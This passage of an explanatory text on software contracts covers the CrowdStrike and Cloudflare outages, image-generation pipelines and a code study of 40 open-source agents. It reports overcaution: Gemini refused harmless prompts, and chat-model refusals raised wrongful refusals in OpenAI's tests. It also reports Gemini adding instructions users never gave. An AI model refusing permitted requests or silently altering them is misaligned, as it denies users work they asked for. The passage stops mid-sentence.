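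NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) estimates that the orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA ran as one project, were underfunded by at least 30%. Together they cost about $190 million, slightly less than the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission alone. The team held that the resulting shortage of analysis, testing and preparation contributed to both losses.

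The navigators corrected the software for the lander, and NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, reports that the lander reached Mars on the right trajectory but then crashed. The assessment team thought the software had most probably shut down the engines above the surface because the leg sensors briefly indicated a touchdown when the legs unfolded during the descent. This would have been another well-formed signal with the wrong meaning. A systems test could have revealed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors wired incorrectly during the test, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

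## CrowdStrike's 2024 outage: a validator with the wrong specification

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent new detection data to sensors on Windows, and computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike had checked the data file before release, unlike the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file, which nobody had tested against its specification. But CrowdStrike's checking program used a specification that the sensor's own code did not meet.

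CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports detectable disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34%. At a congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell spoke of grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems, and cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Shaw (2026) recalls in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that the disruption lasted for days because staff had to restart many of the machines by hand.

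### The parts and their field counts

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions, which contain new code, and between versions it sends out data specifying what behaviour the existing code should look for. These data updates let the company respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024) describes the parts involved. A template type is a set of fields that describe an event. Version 7.11 of the sensor had added one for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Detection engineers write rules, which CrowdStrike calls template instances, with a pattern for each field. A content file, here Channel File 291, carries the rules to the sensors.

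| Part | What it does | Number of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Template type definition | Lists the fields and the kind of data in each | 21 |
| Content Validator | Checks content files against the definition before release | 21 |
| Channel File 291 | Carries the rules to the sensors | 21 |
| Integration code | Passes the data about an event to the interpreter | 20 |
| Content Interpreter | Compares the data with the patterns in the rules | Did not check |

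The Content Validator ran on CrowdStrike's side, while the integration code and the Content Interpreter ran on the customer's machine, inside the Windows kernel, the most trusted part of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies put code there because kernel code can observe the whole system, start early enough to catch malware that loads at boot, and resist attempts to switch it off. But kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can.

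In design-by-contract terms, the interpreter's precondition was that the data include a value for every field a rule might test. The integration code, the caller, violated this precondition by supplying one value too few.

### A read past the end of an array

The failure on 19 July took six steps:

1. CrowdStrike released two new rules for named pipes. One of them had a specific pattern in field 21, where every earlier rule had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything.
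2. The Content Validator compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them.
3. Sensors downloaded the new version of Channel File 291 and loaded it.
4. When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, the integration code prepared an array of 20 pointers. Each pointer led to a record with the length and location of one string.
5. To test field 21, the interpreter looked up the 21st pointer. The array had ended, so it read the next eight bytes in memory and treated them as a pointer.
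6. The interpreter tried to read from the address in those bytes. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Just before the last step, the code checked whether the pointer was null, meaning zero. It was not, and the addresses in CrowdStrike's crash dump (a record of memory at the moment of failure) show why. The record for the first string began exactly where the array ended, so the code read the first eight bytes of that record, which probably included the string's length, as a pointer. A null check can catch an empty entry within the array, but here the code needed to check whether the entry existed.

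The system could not recover after the read, so a check had to come before it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the interpreter was designed to handle errors from problematic content gracefully but could not do so with this one. According to the Windows debugger's description of the crash, ordinary exception handling cannot protect against this kind of memory fault.

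The sensor had also checked the file on arrival. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor accepts files only from a server with the expected certificate and compares each file's checksum with the one CrowdStrike supplies. These checks established that the file came from CrowdStrike and had arrived intact. Like the packet checksums in the end-to-end argument, they could not show that the file would work at its destination.

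Microsoft examined crash reports from customers and confirmed that the sensor's driver had read outside its permitted memory. It also found that the driver had read Channel File 291, but did not trace how the file led to the crash. The explanation that there were 21 fields but only 20 values therefore comes from CrowdStrike alone, although the dump it published supports this, since it shows 20 valid pointers followed by an invalid one.

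### Why months of use revealed nothing

Customers had been running the mismatched code since 28 February, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11. During development, CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases using a content file with hand-selected data. Every rule in that file had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches any value, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value.

On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test with a rule designed to match any value. Such a rule is good for checking whether the sensor slows a computer down or produces too many alerts, but poor at finding a missing input, because it accepts whatever it gets. The company released the first real rule the same day and three more in April. All four used the wildcard and worked as expected.

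CrowdStrike says it released the July rules because of the testing in March, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these was evidence about field 21, because the tests and earlier rules had never used it and the validator took the number of inputs from the definition. Ariane 4's flights likewise provided no evidence about horizontal bias values that they never reached.

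### Extra field or missing value

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published on the same day as the full analysis, says that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), CrowdStrike's statement to Congress, likewise describes "an extra input for which there was no defined action". By this account, the sensor was working correctly and the file was too long for it.

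The full analysis puts the fault in the sensor. The file provided only patterns, and the sensor's integration code was supposed to provide the inputs to compare with them. The earlier rules already had a 21st pattern, a wildcard. If an extra field had been enough to cause the crash, the first rule would have caused it in March. CrowdStrike also corrected the sensor to supply 21 inputs, which suggests that the definition had been right.

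The company's description of the validator has the same ambiguity. CrowdStrike attributes the approval of the file to a "logic error" in the Content Validator, but the validator's job was to check files against the definition, and the file matched it. Dartmouth's *CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), which appeared before the full analysis, objected to the term "logic error" because such an error can occur anywhere and the term doesn't indicate how to prevent it. It is more useful to say that nobody had compared the definition with the integration code.

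### Which correction would have been enough

CrowdStrike made changes at every stage from writing the sensor to releasing a rule. The table groups them by stage and shows what each would have done in July if it had been the only safeguard.

| Place | Correction | Would it have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The compiler checks the number of inputs for each template type | Yes, months earlier |
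| Integration code | The sensor supplies 21 values | Yes |
| Content Interpreter | A bounds check confirms that an array entry exists before reading it | Yes, but the rule still could not work |
| Content Validator | A new check rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Yes, if the validator has the sensor's true number |
| Testing | Tests use a specific pattern in every field, and every new rule gets its own test | Yes, if the tests run the real integration code and interpreter |
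| Release | Rules go to small groups of machines first | No, but far fewer machines would have crashed |

The compile-time check acts earliest. CrowdStrike wrote it on the day of the outage, put it into use eight days later, and used it to confirm that no other template type had the same mismatch. However, it compares only the number of fields. If the definition and the integration code both had 21 fields but listed two of them in a different order, the compiler would accept them and the bounds check would never trigger. The interpreter would then compare patterns with the wrong data without signalling an error, as happened with the orbiter's impulse values. A test with a specific pattern in each field could catch this.

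The bounds check would have kept the computers running, which mattered most on 19 July. But the rule would still have detected nothing, because the check could not supply the missing value. Unless the sensor also reported the problem, engineers might have believed that customers had protection they lacked.

Staged release depends on some machines failing first. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected devices, 85,000 would still have crashed. But the crash came with the next notification about a named pipe, so even a small group would very probably have revealed the flaw, provided that CrowdStrike waited for the results before continuing. Dartmouth objects that staging only collects a sample of a flaw's effects and may not limit the damage. That objection is fair for rare failures but too pessimistic for this one.

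The company already released sensor code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to the detection data. Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike* (2024) criticises the root cause analysis for not explaining how the system came to lack staged releases, and asks, for example, whether customers had ever requested them. Swalwell said at the hearing that Symantec, another security firm, had crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that detection data now also goes out in stages, that customers can lock their machines to a particular version of it, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to safe mode.

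### Upstream validation and checks at the point of use

An upstream check protects the program that uses the data only if both follow the same specification. CrowdStrike's validator checked the file only against a definition that did not match the sensor on customers' machines. A more thorough check against the same definition would still have approved the file.

A single specification is harder to get right when several versions of the consumer are in use. When CrowdStrike began to distribute the corrected sensor, some machines supplied 21 values and others still supplied 20, so no single number in the validator was correct for all of them. CrowdStrike made the validator accept only wildcards in field 21, which was safe for both versions but left the field useless. A bounds check avoids this problem because it uses the length of the array in memory. A harness that validates tool calls against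 a stored schema has the same problem as the validator if the tool has changed since the schema was stored.

Dartmouth proposes automatically generating input-checking code from one machine-readable description of the data, because programmers who write these checks by hand will eventually miss a case. CrowdStrike already had such a description, a definition that supplied the validator's rules and controlled the form in which engineers wrote detection rules. But nothing ensured that the integration code matched it. The proposal would have prevented this outage only if CrowdStrike had also generated the integration code from the definition, or at least compared the two, as the compiler now does.

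Checking upstream still has an advantage over checking on the customer's machine. If the validator rejects a rule, an engineer can correct it before anyone depends on it. When a check fails on the customer's machine, the program has to decide by itself what to do next, and a wrong decision can do as much damage as having no check.

This happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, on 18 November 2025. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a change to database permissions filled an internally generated file with duplicate entries. A machine learning model used the features listed in this file to recognise bots. The program that read the file normally used about 60 features and allowed at most 200. It correctly detected that the new file exceeded the limit but did not handle the resulting error, so it crashed and websites returned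 error pages for about three hours. An older version of the program did not crash but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

Cloudflare has since committed to treating configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as user input. Its staff ended the main outage by manually replacing the file with an earlier version. The program could have kept using that version when the new file failed the check.

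## Chat models that call image generators

In many products, a chat model talks to the user, writes a description of the picture and sends it to a separate image generator, which has access only to what the chat model sends. A program can count the fields in a CrowdStrike rule or the features in a Cloudflare file, but most of this call is free text, and no count shows whether the text asks for the right picture. Google had to switch off part of one such product in February 2024, reportedly because the chat model was adding instructions that users had not given.

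### From a request to a picture

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCast*, set out the procedure step by step. Their benchmark has 320 tasks, each of which asks for a series of pictures showing how a scene develops, such as a robot sorting four oranges into two bowls. In one configuration, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra acts as the controller (the orchestrator) and Google's Nano Banana Pro as the generator:

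```
pool    = the user's images
context = the user's request and images
for each picture in the series:
    prompt, references = controller(context)    # references come from the pool
    picture = generator(prompt, references)     # the generator gets nothing else
    add picture to pool
    add prompt, references and picture to context
```

The generator keeps nothing between calls, so if the bowl in the fourth picture has to match the one in the first, the controller must attach a picture that shows it. The controller receives every finished picture and can take it into account in the next prompt, but it cannot retry. A bad picture therefore stays in the pool, and the controller may choose it as a reference for the next picture.

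Dividing the work between a chat model and an image generator improves results. Nano Banana Pro scored 42.8 out of 100 by itself and 61.2 when GPT-6 Astra wrote its prompts. In tasks with four pictures, its accuracy fell from 67.7 on the first picture to 48.7 on the last when it worked by itself, and from 82.6 to 76.4 with GPT-6 Astra. A stronger chat model does not always add much, though. GPT-Image-2, an older generator, gained only marginally when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.5.

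Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-I*, use a different format. Their language model writes an illustrated answer and inserts a tag wherever a picture belongs. Each tag names one of four sources: web image search, an image generator, Python code for charts, or an image editor. The content of an edit tag looks like this:

```
{"source": "edit", "description": "Living room",
 "params": {"img_index": 0, "prompt": "Make the armchair green"}}
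```

An ordinary program finds the tags, calls the tools and replaces the tags with the resulting images. Image 0 is the first in the sequence. Because the language model writes the whole answer in one pass, it may have to describe an edit to an image that does not exist yet.

### Faults at the hand-overs

Suppose again that a user wants to replace a sofa in a photograph of a living room with a green armchair. The request can go wrong in several ways before the generator starts.

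| Fault | Example | What could reveal it before the call |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reference | The prompt mentions "the same room", but the call includes no photograph | A rule that every edit must include an image |
| Wrong reference | The call includes a photograph of the bedroom | A comparison with the conversation |
| Lost constraint | The user wanted to keep the lamp, but the prompt omits it | A comparison with the conversation |
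| Added instruction | The prompt puts a person in the armchair | A comparison with the conversation |
| Impossible request | The user wants a shape of picture that the tool cannot produce | The schema, if the model passes the request on unchanged |

Most of these failures involve preconditions about intent, which no check inside the tool can establish. Referring to images by number gives only limited protection. If an answer contains three images, their indices are 0, 1 and 2. A model that counts from 1 will write index 1 for the first image, and the editor will change the second. A range check catches this mistake only when the user wants to edit the last image, because the model then writes index 3, which does not exist.

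The chat model can also hide the fact that a request is impossible, as constrained output does when it replaces an unsupported size. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* lists three sizes that OpenAI's generator DALL·E 3 offered in ChatGPT, the widest being 1792 by 1024 pixels. If a user asked for a banner three times as wide as it was high, the chat model could explain that this was impossible or choose the widest size without comment. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT also translated every request into English first, and translation can also drop a constraint.

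An added instruction is often deliberate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that GPT-4 expanded vague requests into detailed prompts to get more compelling pictures. OpenAI also used this step to remove public figures' names and to vary the people shown, because the generator by default tended to show people who looked white, female and young. Microsoft's version of the service automatically rewrote every request. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* shows that the calling program receives the new text in a field named revised_prompt. A harness can compare this text with the original, but it has to do so on every call because the same request may produce a different rewrite each time.

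### Google's pause in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app at the beginning of February 2024. About three weeks later, it stopped the app from generating pictures of people, after users received images such as racially diverse Nazis. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

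Raghavan does not explain how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse. Imagen 2, the generator behind the app, would then have received an instruction the user never gave. Platformer also blames the rewriting for Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white men, but Raghavan treats excessive caution as a separate fault.

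Google had good reasons to want variety. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players hasn't said what they should look like. Platformer adds that image generators tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. The intervention therefore suited many requests, but it did harm when the request already determined how people should look.

Google has not described the fault in terms of contracts, but one can analyse the reported rewriting as a step that ran without its precondition:

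- P: the request leaves open what the people look like.
- C: the chat model adds a range of ethnicities and genders to the prompt.
- Q: the new prompt asks for a range of people and keeps everything the user asked for.

On this reading, C ran whether or not P was true. When P is false, Q is impossible, because no prompt can both keep an appearance fixed and vary it.

Testing P requires general knowledge, which the chat model has and a list of keywords lacks. Raghavan mentions "someone walking a dog" as a request that leaves appearance open and "a Black teacher in a classroom" as one that does not. A search for words about ethnicity would separate those two, but it would fail on Platformer's example of German soldiers from the 1930s, where the historical setting determines their appearance and the prompt contains no such word.

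OpenAI had already adopted a condition of this kind when it launched DALL·E 3 in October 2023. The system was to rewrite only prompts that were "ungrounded", meaning not specific enough. Early versions still added people to scenes that had none and gave human features to nonhuman things. OpenAI also found that a second language model could improve compliance with its rewriting rules. The released version scored 64.0 on an internal scale, and adding a specially trained rewriter raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI left the rewriter out to keep the system simple and fast.

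OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test for Google's problem, using prompts such as "The founding fathers" that make the subjects' appearance clear without mentioning it. DALL·E 3 produced the expected attributes 92% of the time. A written condition evidently helps, but a language model that applies it will still get some cases wrong. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had too few resources to do it in the time available.

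Google immediately stopped the app from generating pictures of people. This prevented false depictions of people but also blocked ordinary requests, such as one for a picture of a dog walker. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

### Layers of checks in OpenAI's image tools

OpenAI has published more detail than Google about where it places its checks. Besides the documents on DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, it released the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* in April 2026 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* in September 2026. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of such documents, now also lists a card for version 2.6.

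| Product | Chat model | Prompt and input images | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Can refuse, and rewrites prompts | Text classifiers and blocklists | Image classifiers |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Can refuse to call the generator | Text and image classifiers | Classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies |
| Images 2.0 (2026) | In "thinking" mode, turns unsafe requests into safe ones | Classifiers before the call, then a reasoning model | The same reasoning model |
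| Images 2.5 (2026) | No separate check listed | Language-model checks before the call, then a reasoning model that also considers prompt and images together | The same reasoning model |

OpenAI had a reason from the start to check the finished picture, because harmless words can describe a forbidden picture and an ordinary request sometimes produced a suggestive one. Unsafe-looking prompts could also produce safe pictures, as OpenAI found when it trained an image classifier for sexual content and first labelled pictures by whether their prompts had looked unsafe. After it cleaned up the labels and made other improvements, the classifier caught 88.1% of the offending images in one test set and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones. The first version had caught about as many but wrongly flagged 22.3%.

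Of the four documents, only the GPT-4o addendum reports wrongful refusals by the whole system. OpenAI ran the same prompts with and without refusals by the chat model, and kept the prompt and picture checks active in both cases.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe output without → with chat refusals | Wrongful refusal without → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
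| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

In the two adversarial sets, letting the chat model refuse requests blocked slightly more unsafe output but caused many more wrongful refusals. A likely reason is that the chat model has to decide before the image exists, so it must predict what the generator would draw. In realistic scenarios, letting it refuse had almost no effect on unsafe output or wrongful refusals.

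OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach. With GPT-4o, for example, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to prevent altogether with DALL·E 3. It stayed strict about children and at launch did not let users edit realistic photographs of them. The classifier that enforced this recognised 97% of such photographs in a test, but a fifth of the images it labelled as realistic photographs of children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to fail closed by treating doubtful cases as children.

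For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI let the generator run on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then measured which of the 685 violating pictures the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped. The prompt check caught 77.2% and the image check 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed about 20 (685 × 0.228 × 0.127), so their mistakes are somewhat related, but not strongly.

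In thinking mode, the model often turned a forbidden request into a harmless one, and only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The two checks caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode, 87.5%, perhaps because the remaining ones were harder to recognise. The share of safe outcomes was still almost the same, at 99.2% in thinking mode and 99.1% in standard mode. The percentage of violations that one layer catches therefore means little without the results of the layers before it. Turning forbidden requests into safe ones is also prompt rewriting, and like Google's, it needs a condition, because rewriting a harmless request would change what the user asked for.

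OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on a different set of adversarial prompts. The two versions of the new generator let through unsafe pictures for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, and neither difference was statistically significant. Analyzing the prompt and input images together addresses a weakness, since a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can combine into a harmful edit. But OpenAI reports no rate of wrongful refusals for either 2026 product. A system that refused every request would produce no unsafe pictures, so these results cannot show whether the checks have become more accurate or only stricter.

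### Why a generator has no exact contract

Safety checks have a written policy to enforce, but it is harder to write a contract requiring that a picture be the one the user wanted. A precondition on the form of the call excludes very little, because almost any text is a valid prompt, including one that contradicts itself or describes the wrong room.

The generator also seldom reports that it cannot do what the prompt asks, so it can look more reliable than it is. Someone who requests pictures of the solution to an unsolvable puzzle will probably receive pictures of something that looks like a solution. Guo and colleagues therefore handle code and pictures differently. When Python code for a chart fails, their system passes the error message to a model, which corrects the code and tries again. A poor picture comes with no error message, so the system gets one candidate from the generator and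 another from image search, and a model chooses the one that fits the request better. In training, Guo and colleagues also had to add extra tasks that required code or search, because these tools failed more often than the generator and the language model might otherwise have learned to avoid them.

The postcondition is also a problem. What a picture must show depends on the prompt, so each request would need its own postcondition. Yan and colleagues wrote these by hand for their benchmark. For the oranges, they gave the judge, another language model, a note saying that the large bowl must end up holding exactly three oranges and the small bowl one, and that all other bowls and the drawer must be empty. Such a note makes part of the task checkable, but it cannot cover everything that might look wrong.

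It helps to separate the part of a postcondition that can be checked exactly from the part that needs judgement. Guo and colleagues do this in the reward that trains their model. If a task requires four pictures, an answer with three scores 3/4 = 0.75 for quantity, and an answer with five scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The system multiplies the judge's score for visual quality by this quantity score, so the wrong number of pictures lowers the reward however good they look.

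### Scoring the output and trying again

Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture good, so many systems generate one, have a model score it, and try again if the score is too low. OpenAI used a simple version of this method for DALL·E 3. When a classifier detected sexual content, the system ran the prompt again and steered the generator away from similar images. On prompts designed to provoke such content, its rate fell to 0.7%.

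*HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate loop at the travel company Expedia Group, which turns photographs into marketing videos. The photograph supplies part of the postcondition, because the video must not show a building or an object that isn't there. The system calculates blur, contrast, brightness and noise with simple formulas and estimates camera movement with specialised vision models. A language model that can read images then looks for objects that merge, vanish or appear from nowhere, and rates how serious each fault is. Another component uses these faults to choose a remedy, such as a clearer prompt, gentler camera movement, a different photograph or a different generator. The loop ends when the video passes, the budget runs out or a human takes over.

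Sakpal and colleagues first compared the scoring step with creative experts' decisions on 146 clips. The experts agreed with 88% of its approvals, and it approved 74% of the clips they had approved. General-purpose models given a short instruction did much worse. One, Qwen3-VL-8B, approved every clip the experts had approved, but they agreed with only 28% of its approvals. A second check by a language model is therefore of little use unless someone has worked out which faults it should look for.

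With regeneration switched on, experts accepted 1,126 of the 1,158 clips that the system approved, or 97%. That rate is high, but it doesn't account for how many good clips the system discarded or how many attempts each approved clip took. The system has produced over 70,000 videos. At the same rate, experts would reject about 2,000 of them, and the routine follow-up covers only 1–5% of approved clips.

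Long videos make early checks more valuable, because each segment starts from the last frame of the one before. *A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks the frames at the boundaries of each segment before checking the segment itself. A language model scores them from 1 to 10 on criteria such as whether a character still looks the same. The system makes three candidates at a time, keeps the best, improves the prompt or edits the frame, and repeats this once. It stops early if the average score reaches 9. If no candidate reaches 9, the system fails open by using the best one, whereas the Expedia system can hand over to a human.

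On one-minute videos, this method scored 0.90 for story coherence, compared with 0.75 for the best competitor. Seven human evaluators gave it an average of 4.68 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the next best method. The human ratings matter because the automatic coherence score came from a model in the same family as the one inside the loop, and related models may overlook the same faults.

Extra attempts explain part of the gain. Do and colleagues let competing methods generate as many candidates as A2RD and keep the best one, which raised the consistency of one method, VideoMemory, from 0.65 to 0.71. A2RD was still ahead, scoring 0.73 without its refinement loop and 0.78 with it. With the loop, A2RD generates up to six videos and six images per segment, or as many as 48 videos for a one-minute film in eight segments. A version that needs less computation checks only the boundary frames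 and then generates all segments at once. Its coherence drops to 0.81, but with enough hardware, the wait for video generation falls from 16 rounds to one.

Yan and colleagues tested the same idea on their benchmark by letting GPT-6 Astra inspect and revise pictures from the generator GPT-Image-2.5. The generator's score rose from 72.8 to 80.2, and to 82.4 when Astra also wrote code to simulate the scene first, though some of these simulations took more than an hour. On tasks where marks in an image show what should change and where, however, inspection lowered the score from 76.7 to 69.5. In one towel-folding task, the agent correctly noticed a wrong step and supplied its own simulation as a reference. The generator then drew implausible towels, so the agent needed another approach to repair the fault.

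### When one model both converses and draws

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into the chat model GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the model can build on the images and text already in the chat, so users can refine a picture through conversation. In principle, this removes the hand-over where constraints or references get lost, because the model that draws the picture also has the conversation.

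In OpenAI's product, however, the chat model still starts a picture with a tool call, and the checks on the prompt run after that call. Yan and colleagues likewise reached GPT-Image-2.5 through a tool that GPT-6 Astra called. They count a language model and a separate generator as "unified" if both work through a shared interface. A product can therefore look like a single model to its users and still use a tool call internally. The call is useful for safety because a program can inspect the prompt before anything is drawn. Without it, the program could check only the user's messages and the finished picture.

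GPT-4o scored 97% on the test with historical figures, up from DALL·E 3's 92%. Losing or adding fewer instructions in the hand-over could explain the gain, but OpenAI had also replaced the whole generator, so the hand-over may not be the reason. Guo and colleagues also argue that one model cannot do every visual job. A user who needs a real photograph of the Eiffel Tower or an exact chart of sales figures is better served by a search engine or a plotting program, and calling those requires hand-overs again.

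Using a single model doesn't remove the reason for rewriting prompts either. When a prompt for one person left gender open, GPT-4o drew a man 79% of the time, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI planned to reduce this imbalance through further training with more diverse examples. Training can overcorrect, as rewriting did at Google. The error would be harder to trace, because a harness can log a rewritten prompt and compare it with the request, while a tendency in the model's weights becomes visible only across many pictures.

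## Forty open-source agents: which checks exist and which are missing

OpenAI has published where it checks prompts and pictures, but for most agents, the only way to find out where checks happen is to read the code. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the code of 40 popular open-source agents for *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They examined 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Most had checks, but very few had all the checks they needed.

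### A contract around the model

Weng and colleagues refer to each of these places as a call site. An agent's main loop contains one, but programs also call models to summarise a long conversation, write code or judge whether an action is safe. The study draws its contract around the model, whereas the contract for edit_image was drawn around the tool. The same check therefore has two names:

| When the check happens | Name in the study | Name from the tool's side |
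|---|---|---|
| Before the harness calls the model | Precondition | None, since no tool call exists yet |
| In the request to the model | Prompt constraint | Advice to the orchestrator |
| After the model replies, before the tool runs | Postcondition | Precondition |
| After the tool returns its result | Precondition of the next model call | Postcondition |

When a harness looks up image_id before it calls edit_image, the same check covers a postcondition of the model and a precondition of the tool. The study's figures on postconditions are therefore the most relevant to tool calls. Because no code determines what a model replies, these postconditions are guaranteed only where the program checks them.

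Weng and colleagues also rank constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. For example, an assistant may have a rule never to overwrite a user's original photograph. The rule is **prompt-only** if it appears in the prompt and nothing checks that the model complied. It is **code-checked** if the harness compares the output path with the original's path and rejects a match. It is **capability-bound** if the assistant's only writing tool creates new files. A model error or an injected instruction can break a prompt-only rule, and a bug in the check can break a code-checked one. According to the study, a capability-bound rule cannot fail, because the assistant has no tool that can overwrite a file.

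That last claim holds only if the harness prevents the model from using the tools it withholds. Leaving a tool out of the list the model reads hides the tool but doesn't block calls to it. The agent Goose accepted the names of tools it had not offered. In tests of JARVIS, an agent that passes tasks to other AI models, the orchestrator invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and the program used them.

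### Measuring checks that are not there

Anyone who reads the code can list the checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. Weng and colleagues needed a separate account of what each call site ought to check, and they produced it with four AI agents, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve. Its description had to remain true if someone replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
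2. The second saw only this description and derived the expected contract.
3. The third saw only the code and extracted the implemented contract.
4. The fourth compared the two contracts and gave a verdict on every expected constraint.

The second agent could add a constraint only if it could describe a failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint also had to allow all legitimate behaviour and cover something the other constraints did not.

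STORM, an agent that writes encyclopedia-style articles, shows why it helps to separate what the task requires from what the code checks. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Someone who starts from the code sees a check after the call and could miss that letting only appropriate topics through requires a clear yes.

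Two authors then independently reviewed the agents' work and a third settled their 604 disagreements, for a total of 17,428 judgements. They reviewed samples from the two largest steps and every item from the others.

Their agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On Cohen's kappa, another common measure, it was between 0.33 and 0.98. Kappa was lowest for whether the descriptions were free of implementation details, a property the whole design depends on.

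AC1 and kappa diverge when almost every item passes. For example, if two reviewers of 100 descriptions both accept 92, both reject 2, and each reject 3 that the other accepts, AC1 is 0.93 and kappa is 0.37. The reviewers agree on 94 descriptions, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them rejected. AC1 can therefore be high even when reviewers agree poorly about which descriptions are bad. Bad descriptions do not seem to affect the result, however. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as not neutral, and leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

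The expected contract is still a reconstruction. Other analysts might include different constraints, and a developer may have accepted some of the risks on purpose. The study's figures on existing checks do not have this problem because they come from the code alone.

### What the replies control

One reply can contain several outputs, such as a tool call and a note for the user, so Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where the program used each one. They found that 437 (48%) could reach control flow or execution, meaning that they could determine which operation ran next or be run as code. An output that could do this did not necessarily change what happened in a given run.

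Many of these outputs were free text, which is harder to check than a choice from a list. For example, when a reply names files, the coding agent Aider adds all of them to the conversation. Programs ran 66 pieces of generated text as code.

Of the outputs that could reach a decision, 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them before they took effect. Some passed from model to model first, in chains of up to 12 steps in STORM. Counting these chains raises the share of outputs that could reach a decision from 48% to 54%. User confirmation, which the Model Context Protocol recommends for sensitive operations, cannot catch errors in outputs the user never sees.

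### Many checks, few complete contracts

The programs enforced 78% of their 5,017 constraints in code or by restricting capabilities. For 67% of the constraints in prompts, however, they only requested compliance and never verified it. No program can check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned form, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, which analyses stocks, prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code only checks that the reply contains a tool call. A few more lines of code could count the indicators and compare their names with the list.

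The programs implemented 97% of the constraints they applied after the model replied in code. Yet 72% of the postconditions that the calls needed were not fully met. The 97% counts only checks that exist, whereas the 72% is a share of the checks that should exist. Developers wrote 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test whether a value is on a list or within a range. This code is better at keeping the agent running than at finding out whether the reply is acceptable.

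Across all stages, 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints had a gap:

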